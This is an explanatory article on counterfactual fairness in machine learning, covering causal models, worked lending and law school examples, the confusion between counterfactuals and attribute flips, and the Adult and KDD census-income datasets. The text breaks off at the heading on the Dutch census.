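# Counterfactual fairness in machine learning and its tests on census income data

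## What do ordinary fairness measures compare, and what does a causal model add?

A machine-learning model is counterfactually fair if each person would have received the same prediction with a different sex, race or other protected trait, once everything that the trait affects had changed as well. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues proposed this requirement in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) as an alternative to older measures, most of which need only records and predictions. Counterfactual fairness also needs a causal model, which describes how the recorded variables affect one another.

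Much of the testing uses census data, usually from Adult, a public extract of US census records. The task is to use a person's answers about age, schooling, job, working hours and family to predict whether they earn over $50,000 a year. This prediction stands in for decisions such as lending, where a forecast of a person's finances determines what they get.

The outcome, Y, is the true value that the model tries to predict, which is 1 if the person earns over $50,000 and 0 if not. The predictor, Ŷ, is the trained model's prediction of Y. The protected attribute, A, is the trait that should not unfairly affect the prediction. Here it is sex, which the Adult dataset records with two values, so A = 0 for women and A = 1 for men. X stands for all the other columns.

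### Rates, and similar people

Suppose a predictor gives these (invented) results.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Earn over $50,000 | 10 | 30 |
| Predicted to earn over $50,000 | 8 | 24 |
| Predicted to, and do | 6 | 18 |
| Positive predictions, share of everyone | 8% | 24% |
| Positive predictions, share of actual high earners | 60% | 60% |

Demographic parity asks for equal rates of positive predictions in the two groups:

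P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

The bar reads "given". The predictor in the table fails by 16 percentage points. Equal opportunity, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced, applies the same comparison only to people whose true outcome is positive:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)

The predictor passes on this measure because it finds 60% of high earners in each group, 6 of the 10 women and 18 of the 30 men. The two measures would still disagree if the predictor were perfectly accurate, because it would then flag 10 women and 30 men, and the parity gap would grow to 20 points.

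Hardt and colleagues object that demographic parity rules out a perfect predictor whenever the groups' true outcomes differ, and that it ignores who gets picked within each group. A modeller could reach 24% for women by picking 24 of every 100 at random. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) describes a worse case, in which a firm deliberately selects unqualified members of a group so that it can later point to their failures.

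Equal opportunity has its own weakness, because it relies on recorded outcomes that may themselves reflect unfair treatment. If ten more women in the table would have earned over $50,000 but for unequal pay, the measure still ignores their predictions, because it counts only the ten who did earn that much. Kusner and colleagues make this point about arrest records, which show whom the police caught, not who broke the law. In the Adult dataset, men's and women's incomes differ before anyone trains a model. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) applied the parity comparison to income itself in a reconstruction of the dataset and found a gap between men and women, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

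Individual fairness drops the groups and compares people in pairs. Dwork and colleagues let a classifier M assign each person x a probability for each possible prediction, and require for every pair of people x and y that

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here d is the distance between the two people for the task at hand, and D is the distance between their predictions. With a yes-or-no prediction, D can be the difference between their probabilities of a positive prediction. Suppose a woman and a man of the same age and schooling work similar hours, and she gets a 35% chance of a positive prediction while he gets 48%, so D is 0.13. The classifier has treated them unfairly if d puts them 0.05 apart, but not if d counts his being married as a relevant difference and puts them 0.20 apart. The result therefore depends on the choice of d. Dwork and colleagues concede that justifying this choice is among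 the hardest parts of their proposal, and they imagine a regulator or a civil rights organisation supplying the distance. A classifier can also meet the condition trivially by giving everybody the same probabilities.

### Leaving out the sex column

The simplest measure is fairness through unawareness, which requires a predictor Ŷ = f(X) whose inputs X exclude the protected attribute A. The table above shows how little this can achieve. If 8 women and 24 men work at least 50 hours a week, a rule that flags everyone who works that long would flag three times as many men as women without using the sex column.

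Other columns can predict the one that the modeller removed, a problem Hardt and colleagues call "redundant encodings". In Adult, some do so almost perfectly. The relationship column includes the values "husband" and "wife", and *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) discards it for that reason. Less obvious columns also help predict sex. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection* (2023), Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues trained classifiers to guess sex from the rest of an Adult record. They measured AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random man as more likely to be male than a random woman, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. With only sex and marital status removed, the AUC was about 0.94. They then removed everything that correlated strongly with a protected trait, which left years of education, occupation, type of employer,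 capital gains, capital losses and weekly hours. The AUC was still about 0.80.

The classifiers guessed sex correctly about 75% of the time, and guessing "man" for every record would have been right about 68% of the time, so that figure does not mean that the six columns reveal nearly everyone's sex. But a correlation with sex is enough for an income predictor to treat men and women differently. Cornacchia and colleagues trained seven ordinary types of model on both versions of the data. All seven were less accurate on the version with fewer columns, while the equal-opportunity gap shrank for four and grew for three.

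### One gap, several explanations

Women may work fewer hours for pay than men, work in different occupations, or earn less for the same work. Any of these could produce the 8% and 24% in the table, and one might judge a predictor differently in each case. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) give a worked example in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, based on a study of admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. In their first model, 70% of men and 50% of women apply to science departments, which admit 80% of applicants, while arts departments admit 10%. Sex plays no part in the admission decision, but 59% of men and 45% of women get in overall. In their second model, the university ignores the department and admits 24% of men and 10% of women. The gap is 14 points in both models, but it comes entirely from choice of department in the first and entirely from direct discrimination in the second.

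Records by department would be enough to tell these two apart, but Hardt and colleagues prove that more data is not always enough. They construct two worlds in which the attribute and the outcome Y each take the values −1 and 1. In the profiling world, group membership itself affects the odds of a good outcome, such as repaying a loan. Those odds are e^(2a) for a member of group a. The lender also sees X₂, which is Y plus random noise drawn from a standard normal distribution. Seeing X₂ = x multiplies the odds by e^(2x), giving e^(2(a + x)). The best possible score is therefore a + x, which adds or subtracts 1 depending on the person's group.

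In the wealth world, group membership affects wealth, and wealth alone affects repayment, so the best score is wealth and the lender gains nothing by also using group membership. If wealth has the same distribution in each group as the sum a + x had in the other world, and repayment depends on it by the same formula, then the outcome, attribute and best score have the same joint distribution in both worlds. Demographic parity, equal opportunity and every other test that uses only those three quantities therefore give the same result for a score that profiles people by group and a score based on their own wealth. Hardt and colleagues add that even data that include the features can't distinguish the two worlds unless someone attaches meaning to the features or makes causal assumptions about them.

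### The causal model

A causal graph represents such assumptions. It has a node for each variable, an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, and no loops. Five census variables are enough to show how it works.

| Variable | Direct causes | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, A | none | A = U_A |
| Age, G | none | G = U_G |
| Marital status, M | sex, age | M = f_M(A, G, U_M) |
| Weekly hours, H | sex, age, marital status | H = f_H(A, G, M, U_H) |
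| Income over $50,000, Y | all four above | Y = f_Y(A, G, M, H, U_Y) |

The descendants of sex are the variables reachable from it by following arrows: marital status, hours and income. Age is not a descendant because no chain of arrows leads from sex to age.

The right-hand column turns the graph into a structural causal model, which consists of the graph, one structural equation for each variable, and a probability distribution for the noise variables U. A noise variable stands for everything unobserved that helps determine a variable's value. Suppose the equation for hours is H = 30 + 6A + 0.1G + 2M + U_H, with M = 1 for married people. For a married woman of 40, the terms other than U_H add up to 36 hours. If she works 41, her U_H is 5, which reflects her employer's demands, her appetite for work, her childcare and any other influences the census did not ask about. Once the noise variables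 have values, the equations determine all the other variables.

Plečko and Bareinboim point out that the strong assumptions in a causal graph are its missing arrows. Including an arrow from age to hours worked only allows for a direct influence, whose coefficient could be zero, whereas omitting it assumes that there is no such influence.

We can add the predictor, Ŷ, to the graph as another variable, with an arrow from each column it uses. Fairness through unawareness then means deleting the arrow from sex, A, to Ŷ. But Ŷ is still a descendant of sex if the predictor uses hours or marital status.

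The causal graph comes mostly from judgement. *IncomeSCM* (2024), a simulator based on Adult, gives age, sex, race and native country no causes within the data and places income furthest downstream. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) puts the same four variables first in one of its experiments, to stop a graph-learning algorithm from returning "confident but unrealistic edges". Researchers disagree about the order of later variables. *IncomeSCM* places education before marital status, while Nabi and Shpitser's graph for similar data in *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (2017) makes marital status a cause of education.

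The Adult census data do not settle which causal graph is right. In *Causal Humility*, Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) ran three standard algorithms for learning causal graphs on the same Adult columns and got different results. PC found a direct arrow from sex to income, as well as indirect paths through marital status, hours and other columns. GES found a path to income from sex but none from race. FCI, which allows for unobserved common causes, could determine the direction of every arrow on only one path to income from the four personal traits they examined, and that path began at marital status. Anything computed from a causal model of Adult therefore depends on the model's graph being right.

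### Observing and intervening

A causal model also lets us ask what would happen if we intervened on sex. Observing that someone is a woman means looking at the part of the data where A = 0, and the probability that Y = 1 in that part is written P(Y = 1 | A = 0). Intervening on sex means replacing the equation for A with A = 0 for everybody, while leaving the other equations and the noise unchanged. The probability that Y = 1 after this change is written P(Y = 1 | do(A = 0)).

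The observed income gap between women and men can differ from the causal effect of sex on income. Suppose that half of a sample is under 35, but 60% of the women are and only 40% of the men, because of some unobserved influence on who ended up in the data. The noise behind sex and the noise behind age are then correlated. Let the chance of a high income be 5% for younger women, 25% for older women, 15% for younger men and 35% for older men. The observed rates are 13% for women and 27% for men, a gap of 14 points. Intervening on sex in the causal model changes nobody's age, so half the sample is still under 35. The rate is then 15% if everyone is set to "woman" and 25% if everyone is set to "man". The difference of 10 points is the total effect of sex on income, which is the average change when sex changes and all its consequences follow. The other 4 points, which Plečko and Bareinboim call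 spurious, arise because more of the women in the sample are under 35.

A hypothetical case from Nabi and Shpitser is much more extreme. In their example, 99% of men and 1% of women have a criminal conviction. An employer hires 6% of convicted men and 20% of other men, and 1% of convicted women and 5% of other women. The observed hiring rates are almost equal, 5.95% with a conviction and 5.15% without, so comparing them would not reveal that the employer discriminates against people with convictions. If convictions were assigned at random, the rates would be 3.5% and 12.5%.

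Sex may be an easier case. Nabi and Shpitser treat it as randomly assigned at conception, with no earlier cause that could also affect income. If that holds within the sample as well, observing sex and intervening on it give the same average incomes, so the observed gap is the total effect. The causal model can still divide that effect into the parts that act through marriage, through working hours and directly on income. It can also estimate what a particular woman's record would have been had she been a man.

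## What does counterfactual fairness require of a predictor?

To estimate such a record, Kusner and colleagues use a three-step method from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Suppose that weekly hours follow the (invented) equation

Hours = 36 + 6 × sex + noise

where sex is 0 for a woman and 1 for a man, and take a woman who works 40 hours.

1. Abduction infers the noise from her record. A woman's hours are 36 plus noise, so her noise is 4.
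2. Action replaces the equation for sex with sex = 1 and leaves the other equations alone.
3. Prediction solves the altered equations with her own noise, which gives 36 + 6 + 4 = 46.

Suppose a woman works 40 hours and her counterfactual is a man who works 46. If a lender scores people by 0.02 × hours − 0.5, she gets 0.30 and her counterfactual gets 0.42, so the score is not counterfactually fair. An attribute flip, which changes only the sex entry in her record, would not detect this because it compares her with a man who also works 40 hours, and both score 0.30.

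The lender could instead use 0.28 + 0.02 × noise. This gives 0.36 to both the woman and her counterfactual, because they have the same noise. The lender has to know her sex to calculate the score, since the noise equals hours − 36 − 6 × sex. The attribute flip wrongly makes this predictor look unfair, because it changes her sex entry but keeps her hours at 40. A man who works 40 hours has a noise of −2, so the score falls to 0.24.

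| Score | Woman, 40 hours | Attribute flip: man, 40 hours | Counterfactual: man, 46 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 × hours − 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| 0.28 + 0.02 × noise | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.36 |

With more columns, a change in one variable carries through the equations to the variables that depend on it. Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, imagine a bank that rejects a woman with a salary of 35,000 and an account balance of 7,048. In their causal model, gender affects both figures, and her male counterfactual has a salary of 50,796 and a balance of 13,852. They object to comparing her with men who have her salary and balance, because that comparison takes the effect of gender on both figures for granted.

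The noise is harder to recover when a column holds categories, as many census columns do, because a category is usually compatible with a range of noise values. Suppose the noise is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that women work more than 45 hours a week if their noise exceeds 0.8, while men do if theirs exceeds 0.6. A woman who works 45 hours or less could have any noise value from 0 to 0.8. A quarter of that range lies above 0.6, so there is a 25% chance that she would have worked more than 45 hours as a man. Abduction then gives a probability distribution for her noise, and prediction gives one for her counterfactual.

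### The definition

Kusner and colleagues therefore state their requirement in terms of probabilities. A predictor Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for every record x and every value a of the protected attribute,

P(Ŷ_a(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_a′(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every possible prediction y and every other value a′ that the attribute can take.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X = x, A = a | the person's actual record and actual protected attribute |
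| U | the noise variables, with the distribution that abduction infers from that record |
| Ŷ_a(U) | the prediction when the model sets A to its actual value |
| Ŷ_a′(U) | the prediction when the model sets A to a′ and its descendants change accordingly |

Setting A to the value it already has changes nothing, so the left side is the prediction the person actually gets. On the right side, the condition A = a is evidence about who the person is, and the subscript a′ is the intervention that sets A to a′. *Capuchin* (2019), a paper on repairing databases for fairness, calls this combination non-standard, but the definition depends on it.

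The reason is that, with A = a′ in the condition on the right, abduction would infer the noise of a man who works 40 hours, which is −2. Setting his sex to male would leave him at 40 hours, so the test would become an attribute flip. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, give the formula in this altered form and write that the criterion assumes everything else about the individual stays the same. Their main objection, that race and gender may not be the kind of thing one can change in a model, does not depend on this error.

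The definition does not require accuracy. Silva (2024), who co-wrote the original paper, notes in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that a coin toss satisfies the definition. Silva describes the criterion as a filter on the information a predictor may use. A modeller can then look for the most accurate predictor that satisfies the criterion.

A perfectly accurate predictor may fail counterfactual fairness. If sex affects income, a predictor that always matches a person's true income would have given some people a different answer had their sex been different. Such a predictor satisfies equal opportunity, which takes recorded outcomes as given. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, a borrower defaults after a prejudiced employer refuses to hire them. The borrower's protected attribute is among the causes of the default, so under counterfactual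 fairness the lender may not use a prediction that reproduces it.

Silva concedes that an applicant who faces prejudice may still be more likely to default, so a loan based on the fairer prediction could leave them in debt. Silva proposes that institutions share the cost of failure, for example through public funds or tax incentives for banks. That would protect the borrower, but it requires a change in lending policy that a predictor cannot make.

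### Safe inputs

A simple way to meet the definition is to use only variables that the protected attribute A does not affect. Kusner and colleagues prove that any function of these variables, called the non-descendants of A, is counterfactually fair. The proof follows the three steps.

Let W be a non-descendant of A. Both sides of the definition condition on the same record, so abduction gives the same noise distribution on both. Action changes only the equation for A. Because no chain of arrows leads from A to W, neither the equation for W nor any equation that feeds into it uses the value of A. So for each value of the noise, W is the same whether A is a or a′. Prediction then gives W the same distribution on both sides, and the same holds for any function of one or more non-descendants of A.

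The noise variables are themselves non-descendants, since nothing in the model causes them. This is why the lender's second score passes.

Causes of the protected attribute are also non-descendants of it, so if race is protected, the lemma would let a predictor use the race of a person's mother. Kusner and colleagues reply that a modeller who finds this unfair should protect the mother's race as well. Plečko and Bareinboim read that reply as requiring modellers to measure and protect all the ancestors of a protected attribute, and they object that this is rarely possible. Silva answers that the definition never required this, though he accepts blame for confusing wording.

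The converse of the lemma would be that a fair predictor can take only non-descendants as inputs. This is false, because the effects of A on different inputs can cancel. Kusner and colleagues give the example of a car insurer. Aggressive driving, U, causes accidents, Y, and also makes people prefer red cars, X. Members of one race, A, also prefer red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. In a linear model,

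X = αA + βU and Y = γU

An insurer that predicts accidents from car colour alone fits Ŷ = λX. The slope λ is βγv_U / (α²v_A + β²v_U), where v_U and v_A are the variances of U and A. Changing a person's race from a to a′ changes the prediction by λα(a′ − a), so the insurer charges some people more because of their race. If the insurer adds race as an input, least-squares regression gives

Ŷ = (γ/β)X − (αγ/β)A

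Substituting αA + βU for X gives Ŷ = γU, which does not change with race. The predictor is therefore counterfactually fair, even though the lemma's method would exclude both of its inputs. The first predictor was unfair because it left out the race column.

Whether this remedy works depends on the causal graph. An ordinary regression that includes the protected attribute is counterfactually fair in the insurer example only because race there has no effect on accidents. Kusner and colleagues' second example concerns a city that predicts arrests from residents' neighbourhoods. Segregated housing makes neighbourhood depend on race, and heavier policing makes arrests depend on neighbourhood, so Y = γU + θX. Regression on X and A now gives a prediction that contains the term αθA, so it is not counterfactually fair. The remedy also fails if A affects Y directly.

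Cancellation can also happen within a single input. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) gives an example in which A is 0 or 1 and X = 2A + noise, where the noise is also 0 or 1. X is a descendant of A, but whether X is odd or even depends only on the noise, so a predictor that uses only whether X is odd or even is counterfactually fair.

Fawkes and Evans prove that in almost all models with discrete variables, a function of the recorded variables is not counterfactually fair if it uses any descendant of the protected attribute. "Almost all" means that a model with randomly drawn probabilities has zero chance of being an exception. If every recorded variable in these models descends from the protected attribute, the only fair functions of them give everyone the same prediction. The result does not cover continuous variables such as those in the insurer's linear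 model.

### Three levels of assumption

To apply the lemma, the modeller has to find enough non-descendants to predict with. Kusner and colleagues describe three ways to do this, each with stronger assumptions than the last.

A Level 1 predictor uses only recorded non-descendants of the protected attribute. Building one requires knowing which columns the attribute affects, but not the causal model's equations. Few usable columns may remain. With sex as the protected attribute and the causal ordering in *IncomeSCM*, a predictor of income on the Adult data could use age, race and native country, but not education, occupation or hours.

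At Level 2, the modeller assumes that unobserved variables influence the recorded ones without fully determining them. For example, a student's knowledge affects exam scores, so the modeller can estimate knowledge from the scores. The predictor then uses this estimate as an input instead of the scores.

Level 3 makes each variable an exact function of its causes plus an error term, as in the equation for hours. The modeller subtracts the part that the causes explain and gives the remainder to the predictor, which keeps the most information. This method works because the record and the error terms determine each other once the protected attribute is known, a property called invertibility. Guldogan, Sarna and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction*, rely on invertibility for their guarantees and acknowledge that the assumption may seem strong. The category for long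 hours above does not have this property.

Data cannot establish that the equations at Level 3 are right. Plečko and Bareinboim construct two models that have the same causal graph and the same distribution of data but differ in how the noise acts when the protected attribute is 1. In the hours example, the second model would keep a woman's hours at 36 + noise but change a man's from 42 + noise to 42 − noise. If the noise is symmetric around zero, men's recorded hours have the same distribution under both equations. But the woman who works 40 hours would now have worked 38 as a man, instead of 46. The lender's first score would fall to 0.26 for her counterfactual, whereas it rose to 0.42 under the original equation. The lender would still use the original equation to calculate the second score, which would fall from 0.36 to 0.20 and so no longer be fair.

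Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many sets of equations fit the same observations, and that even experiments on every variable could not single out the right one. They recommend treating any model that survives testing as a conjecture. A predictor can therefore be judged counterfactually fair only relative to a causal model.

### Training a fair predictor

FairLearning, the algorithm that Kusner and colleagues propose, takes a causal model as given and trains a predictor on the model's noise variables and the recorded variables that the protected attribute does not affect.

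1. For each person in the training data, draw m values of the noise from its distribution given that person's record and protected attribute.
2. Replace the person's record with m copies, each with one of the drawn values attached.
3. Fit a predictor of the true outcome that takes only the noise and the non-descendants as inputs, by minimising the average error over all the copies.
4. For a new person, infer the distribution of the noise in the same way and report the average prediction over it.

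The algorithm uses the outcome Y to fit the predictor in step 3, but not to infer anyone's noise, because a new applicant has no recorded outcome yet. When the record determines the noise exactly, one copy per person is enough.

When the record does not determine the noise exactly, the average in step 4 can break the guarantee. For example, the woman who works shorter hours has noise between 0 and 0.8. If the fitted predictor is simply the noise, the algorithm reports the average, 0.40. Had she been a man, it would have reported 0.30 if he worked shorter hours and 0.80 if he worked long ones. Her noise is the same in both worlds, so the predictor is fair as a function of the noise. But the algorithm must estimate the noise from the record, and a different record leads to a different estimate. This matters for census data because many of the columns hold categories.

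### The law school experiment

Kusner and colleagues tested their approach on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. The task was to predict students' first-year average grade from their undergraduate grades and their score on the LSAT, the law school entrance exam. The protected attributes were race and sex. Level 1 was impossible because the researchers believed that race and sex affected every other column.

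Their Level 2 model contains one unobserved variable, knowledge, which has a normal distribution and is independent of race and sex. College grades depend on knowledge, race and sex, plus normal noise:

Grades = b + w₁ × knowledge + w₂ × race + w₃ × sex + noise

First-year grades have the same kind of equation. The LSAT score follows a Poisson distribution, which is normally used for counts, with an average that depends on the same three variables. The researchers estimated each student's knowledge and used the estimate to predict first-year grades.

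The Level 3 model has no variable for knowledge. It predicts college grades and LSAT scores from race and sex, then subtracts each prediction from the actual result. The fair predictor uses these two differences as its inputs, so a student counts as strong if their results are high for someone of their race and sex.

The researchers trained on 80% of the students and measured error on the rest. Root mean squared error is the square root of the average squared error, so lower is better.

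| Predictor | Inputs | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | college grades, LSAT, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | college grades, LSAT | 0.894 |
| Level 2 | estimated knowledge | 0.929 |
| Level 3 | the two differences | 0.918 |

The fair predictors made larger errors than the full predictor, by about 6% at Level 2 and 5% at Level 3. Level 3 would be expected to do better because its stronger assumptions let it use more of the information in the two scores.

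To test for fairness, the researchers assumed their Level 2 model was correct. They fitted it to the data, used it to generate students, and generated the same students again with a different race or sex. They then compared the distributions of predicted grades. Changing race shifted the predictions of both the full and the unaware predictor, though those of the unaware predictor shifted less. Changing sex made almost no difference to either predictor's results.

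Predictions appeared fair with respect to sex because sex had little influence in the fitted model. The weights for men and women were 0.93 and 1.06 in the equation for college grades, and 1.1 for both in the equation for LSAT scores. A predictor that relies on grades and LSAT scores will therefore give nearly the same output when a student's sex is changed in the model. This result comes from one fitted model of law students and would not carry over to incomes, where sex may have a large effect on hours and occupation.

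The two fair predictors were almost certain to do well because the simulation was built on their assumptions. Kusner and colleagues anticipate this criticism, replying that researchers usually test causal methods in simulations where the assumptions hold, to see how the methods behave with limited data. This is a reasonable defence of the experiment as a check on the algorithm, but it does not establish whether real law students resemble the simulated ones.

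Kim and Kim (2025), in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models on Educational Datasets*, repeated the exercise with 20,798 of the students. They measured the gap between demographic groups' predictions with the Wasserstein distance, which is the average amount one group's predictions would have to move to match the other's. The distance was 1.03 for a predictor with all the inputs, 0.47 without the protected attributes and 0.13 for a Level 2 predictor. This supports the ranking of the three predictors, but it compares groups of real students rather than each student with a counterfactual.

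Kusner and colleagues also applied a causal model to 38,609 records of men whom New York police stopped in 2014. In the model, arrests, searches and the use of force depend on race and on one unobserved variable, which the researchers labelled criminality. Police arrested 5,659 of the men. According to the model, police would have arrested 3,722 if all the men had been white and 6,439 if all had been Black Hispanic. The researchers present this as an illustration and do not claim a solid theoretical basis for the model.

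### Individuals and averages

Totals like these describe a population, while counterfactual fairness concerns each person in it. A weaker requirement would be that the protected attribute has no effect on average:

P(Ŷ = 1 | do(A = 0)) = P(Ŷ = 1 | do(A = 1))

Suppose a lender would approve 50 of 100 applicants if all of them were women, and the other 50 if all of them were men. The approval rate is 50% either way, so the average effect of sex is zero, but the decision on every applicant depends on sex. Kusner and colleagues argue that society should not be satisfied with a guarantee of zero average effect, since it allows this. Counterfactual fairness rules it out and also implies zero average effect, because if nobody's chances change, the average cannot change.

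Comparing men and women with identical records does not test for counterfactual fairness. In the earlier example, among people who work 40 hours, the women have a noise of 4 and the men −2, so the fair score gives the women 0.36 and the men 0.24. The scores differ because the noise differs, and each person would have received the same score if their sex had been different. Kusner and colleagues make the same point with the equation X = A + U, in which people with the same X and different A must have different U.

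Researchers disagree about how far the definition applies to individuals. Plečko and Bareinboim point out that a record may be compatible with many noise values, and that comparing probabilities averages over all of them. One person's gain could then offset the loss of another with the same record. They contrast this with a stricter requirement that the prediction stay the same for every value of the noise.

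Fawkes and Evans prove that the two requirements are equivalent for any predictor that is a fixed function of its recorded inputs, which includes most predictors in use. Such a predictor gives one definite answer for a person whose inputs are known, so the left side of the definition is a probability of 1 for that answer. The right side must then also be 1, so gains and losses cannot cancel.

The requirements can differ if the predictor is itself random. Suppose a lender tosses a coin for each applicant, approving women on heads and men on tails. Everyone has a 50% chance of approval and would have had the same chance if their sex were different, so the lender satisfies the definition. Yet with the same toss and a different sex, each applicant would have received the opposite decision. A counterexample by Fawkes and Evans has this structure. Kusner and colleagues mention a stricter version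 of their definition that would rule it out, but they prefer the original, partly because they doubt whether added randomness is unfair. Silva regards such predictors as useless in practice.

*Capuchin* raises the more serious difficulty that data cannot reveal individual counterfactuals, because nobody observes the same person both as a woman and as a man. Counterfactual fairness is defined for individuals, but judging whether a predictor is fair to an individual requires choosing between equations like the two for men's hours above, which fit the data equally well.

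### When the counterfactual becomes an attribute flip

Kusner and colleagues explain their criterion as changing A while holding constant everything that does not causally depend on it. Several later texts instead hold everything else constant. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, a survey of fairness methods for incomplete data, use the example of a loan applicant who should get the same decision with another race or gender, "provided all other attributes remain constant". They then give a causal formula and mention structural causal models, in which changing race or gender would also change some of those attributes.

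The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) has the same mismatch. It describes a world where only the protected attribute has changed, then gives the correct formula. Another survey, *The Pursuit of Fairness in Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), requires equal predictions for people with the same relevant features. Kim and Kim illustrate the idea with a female student who becomes male while her academic record stays the same, although their experiments use causal models.

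Google's *Fairness*, a unit of the company's machine-learning course, leaves out the causal model. It tells students to look for two candidates who are identical except for their demographic group and check that the predictions match. Google's glossary defines counterfactual fairness the same way. For the lender, this test would compare the woman with a man who also works 40 hours.

Other papers also distinguish flipping the sensitive attribute from constructing a counterfactual. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) says that changing the sensitive attribute alone does not produce a counterfactual, because other attributes change as a result. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2023), an earlier version of Alvarez and Ruggieri's paper, calls the flip *ceteris paribus* ("all else equal") and the counterfactual *mutatis mutandis* ("changing what needs to be changed"). *A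 Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) says that without the links between features, counterfactual fairness would be indistinguishable from individual fairness.

Flipping the protected attribute accounts for one part of the full counterfactual change in a person's score. *Sequential Conditional Transport on Probabilistic Graphs for Interpretable Counterfactual Fairness* (2024) separates the parts for a simulated person with two other features. The total change is the sum of the changes from flipping the attribute, adjusting the first feature, and then adjusting the second. This total was 43.15 percentage points under one causal graph and 38.09 under another. The flip contributes the same amount under both because it leaves the other features unchanged and doesn't require a graph.

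That makes the flip much easier to compute, but it also lets modellers pass the test by deleting the protected attribute's column. If a predictor doesn't use sex as an input, changing only the sex entry cannot change its prediction. The unaware law school predictor would pass, even though its predictions shifted when Kusner and colleagues changed students' race and let that change affect their grades and exam scores. Wang and colleagues describe an "Unfairness Score", the fraction of people whose predictions would change with their demographic information while all other factors stay fixed. Taken literally, this score is zero for every predictor that omits the protected attribute, however closely the other inputs correlate with it.

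## What do the three census datasets record?

An attribute flip misses more when the protected attribute affects more of the other columns. Census records consist mostly of columns that sex or race could affect, such as schooling, marriage and work. Researchers have tested fairness methods on three census datasets. Adult and KDD Census-Income both come from a US government survey of the mid-1990s, and the third is an extract from the 2001 Dutch census. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) describes all three, along with other public datasets that at least three fairness papers had used.

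Despite their names, the two American datasets come from the Current Population Survey, not the census that the United States holds every ten years. The Census Bureau conducts the survey every month, mainly to measure employment. *Current Population Survey, March 1996*, the Bureau's codebook for a survey two years after Adult's, explains the procedure. Interviewers question about 48,000 households a month, selected to represent the country and each state. Each household takes part for four months in a row and for the same four months a year later. The March survey adds questions on income and work experience for people aged 15 and over.

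Income is reported for the year before the interview, while age, marital status and household relationships are reported as of the interview. Most causal models of these data have an arrow from marital status to income, but for someone who married in January of the interview year, the marriage came after the income was earned.

### Adult

Barry Becker of the computer company Silicon Graphics extracted Adult from the 1994 data. In 1996 he and his colleague Ronny Kohavi donated it to a public archive at the University of California, Irvine (UCI). They meant it as a benchmark for learning algorithms on socially relevant data, according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022). According to the codebook at UCI, it was first used in a 1996 paper by Kohavi that was unrelated to fairness and instead aimed to make a simple type of classifier more accurate.

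Legast, Koutsoviti-Koumeri and colleagues (2024) report in *Exploration of Potential New Benchmark for Fairness Evaluation in Europe* that Adult has since become one of the three most popular datasets for research on fair classification. They also describe an emerging consensus that researchers should avoid all three as benchmarks unless they can justify the choice.

Becker kept only people who were over 16, worked at least some hours, had a survey weight above 1 and had an adjusted gross income above $100. Adjusted gross income is the figure on a US tax return from which the taxpayer then subtracts deductions and exemptions. These filters left 48,842 people. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* page lists 14 columns for each of them:

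- age, sex, race and native country
- education, once as a category and once as a number
- marital status, and relationship to others in the household
- type of employer, occupation and weekly hours
- capital gains and capital losses
- the survey weight

The outcome is whether the person's adjusted gross income exceeds $50,000. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* calls this task contrived because predicting income from such columns has little social use. A lender, for example, can usually ask an applicant for a payslip. The paper also notes that trained, paid interviewers collected the answers, that respondents consented, and that the Census Bureau documented the variables well.

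About 7% of the records are missing the person's type of employer, occupation or native country, and many researchers drop them. Dropping them leaves 45,222 people and raises the share of high earners from 23.93% to 24.78%. Only about 13% of the 3,620 dropped people are therefore high earners.

### KDD Census-Income

Kohavi and Terran Lane donated a second, larger extract in 2000, according to UCI's *Census-Income Database* (2000). The "KDD" in the dataset's name stands for "knowledge discovery in databases" and was part of the name of the UCI archive that held it. The dataset pools the 1994 and 1995 surveys and has 299,285 records of people aged 0 to 90, with about 40 columns. The columns cover most of what Adult does, plus weeks worked in the year, hourly wage, dividends, union membership, citizenship, the countries where the person and both parents were born, and whether the person has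 moved house.

The outcome is again an income over $50,000, but based on total personal income instead of adjusted gross income. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Census-Income (KDD)* (2000) page, the outcome may therefore behave differently from Adult's. The page also states that the survey did not sample everyone at the same rate, so each record has a weight for the number of people it represents. According to the page, analysts should use the weights for any real conclusions, but not as an input to a classifier. Le Quy and colleagues count records without weighting them, so their percentages describe the dataset and not the American population.

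The dataset pools two years of a survey in which households return after a year, so some people interviewed in March 1994 would have answered again in March 1995. The donors split the records at random, with two-thirds for training and one-third for testing, so one person's two records could end up on opposite sides. A predictor would then be tested on some of the same people it was trained on. UCI also counts 67,652 duplicate or conflicting records, almost a quarter of the total. Many of these may be children's records, since a record with no job, income or qualifications has little to distinguish it.

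More than half of the records have a missing value, mostly in four columns about moving house. Le Quy and colleagues delete those columns and then the records that are still incomplete, which leaves 284,556 records.

### The Dutch census

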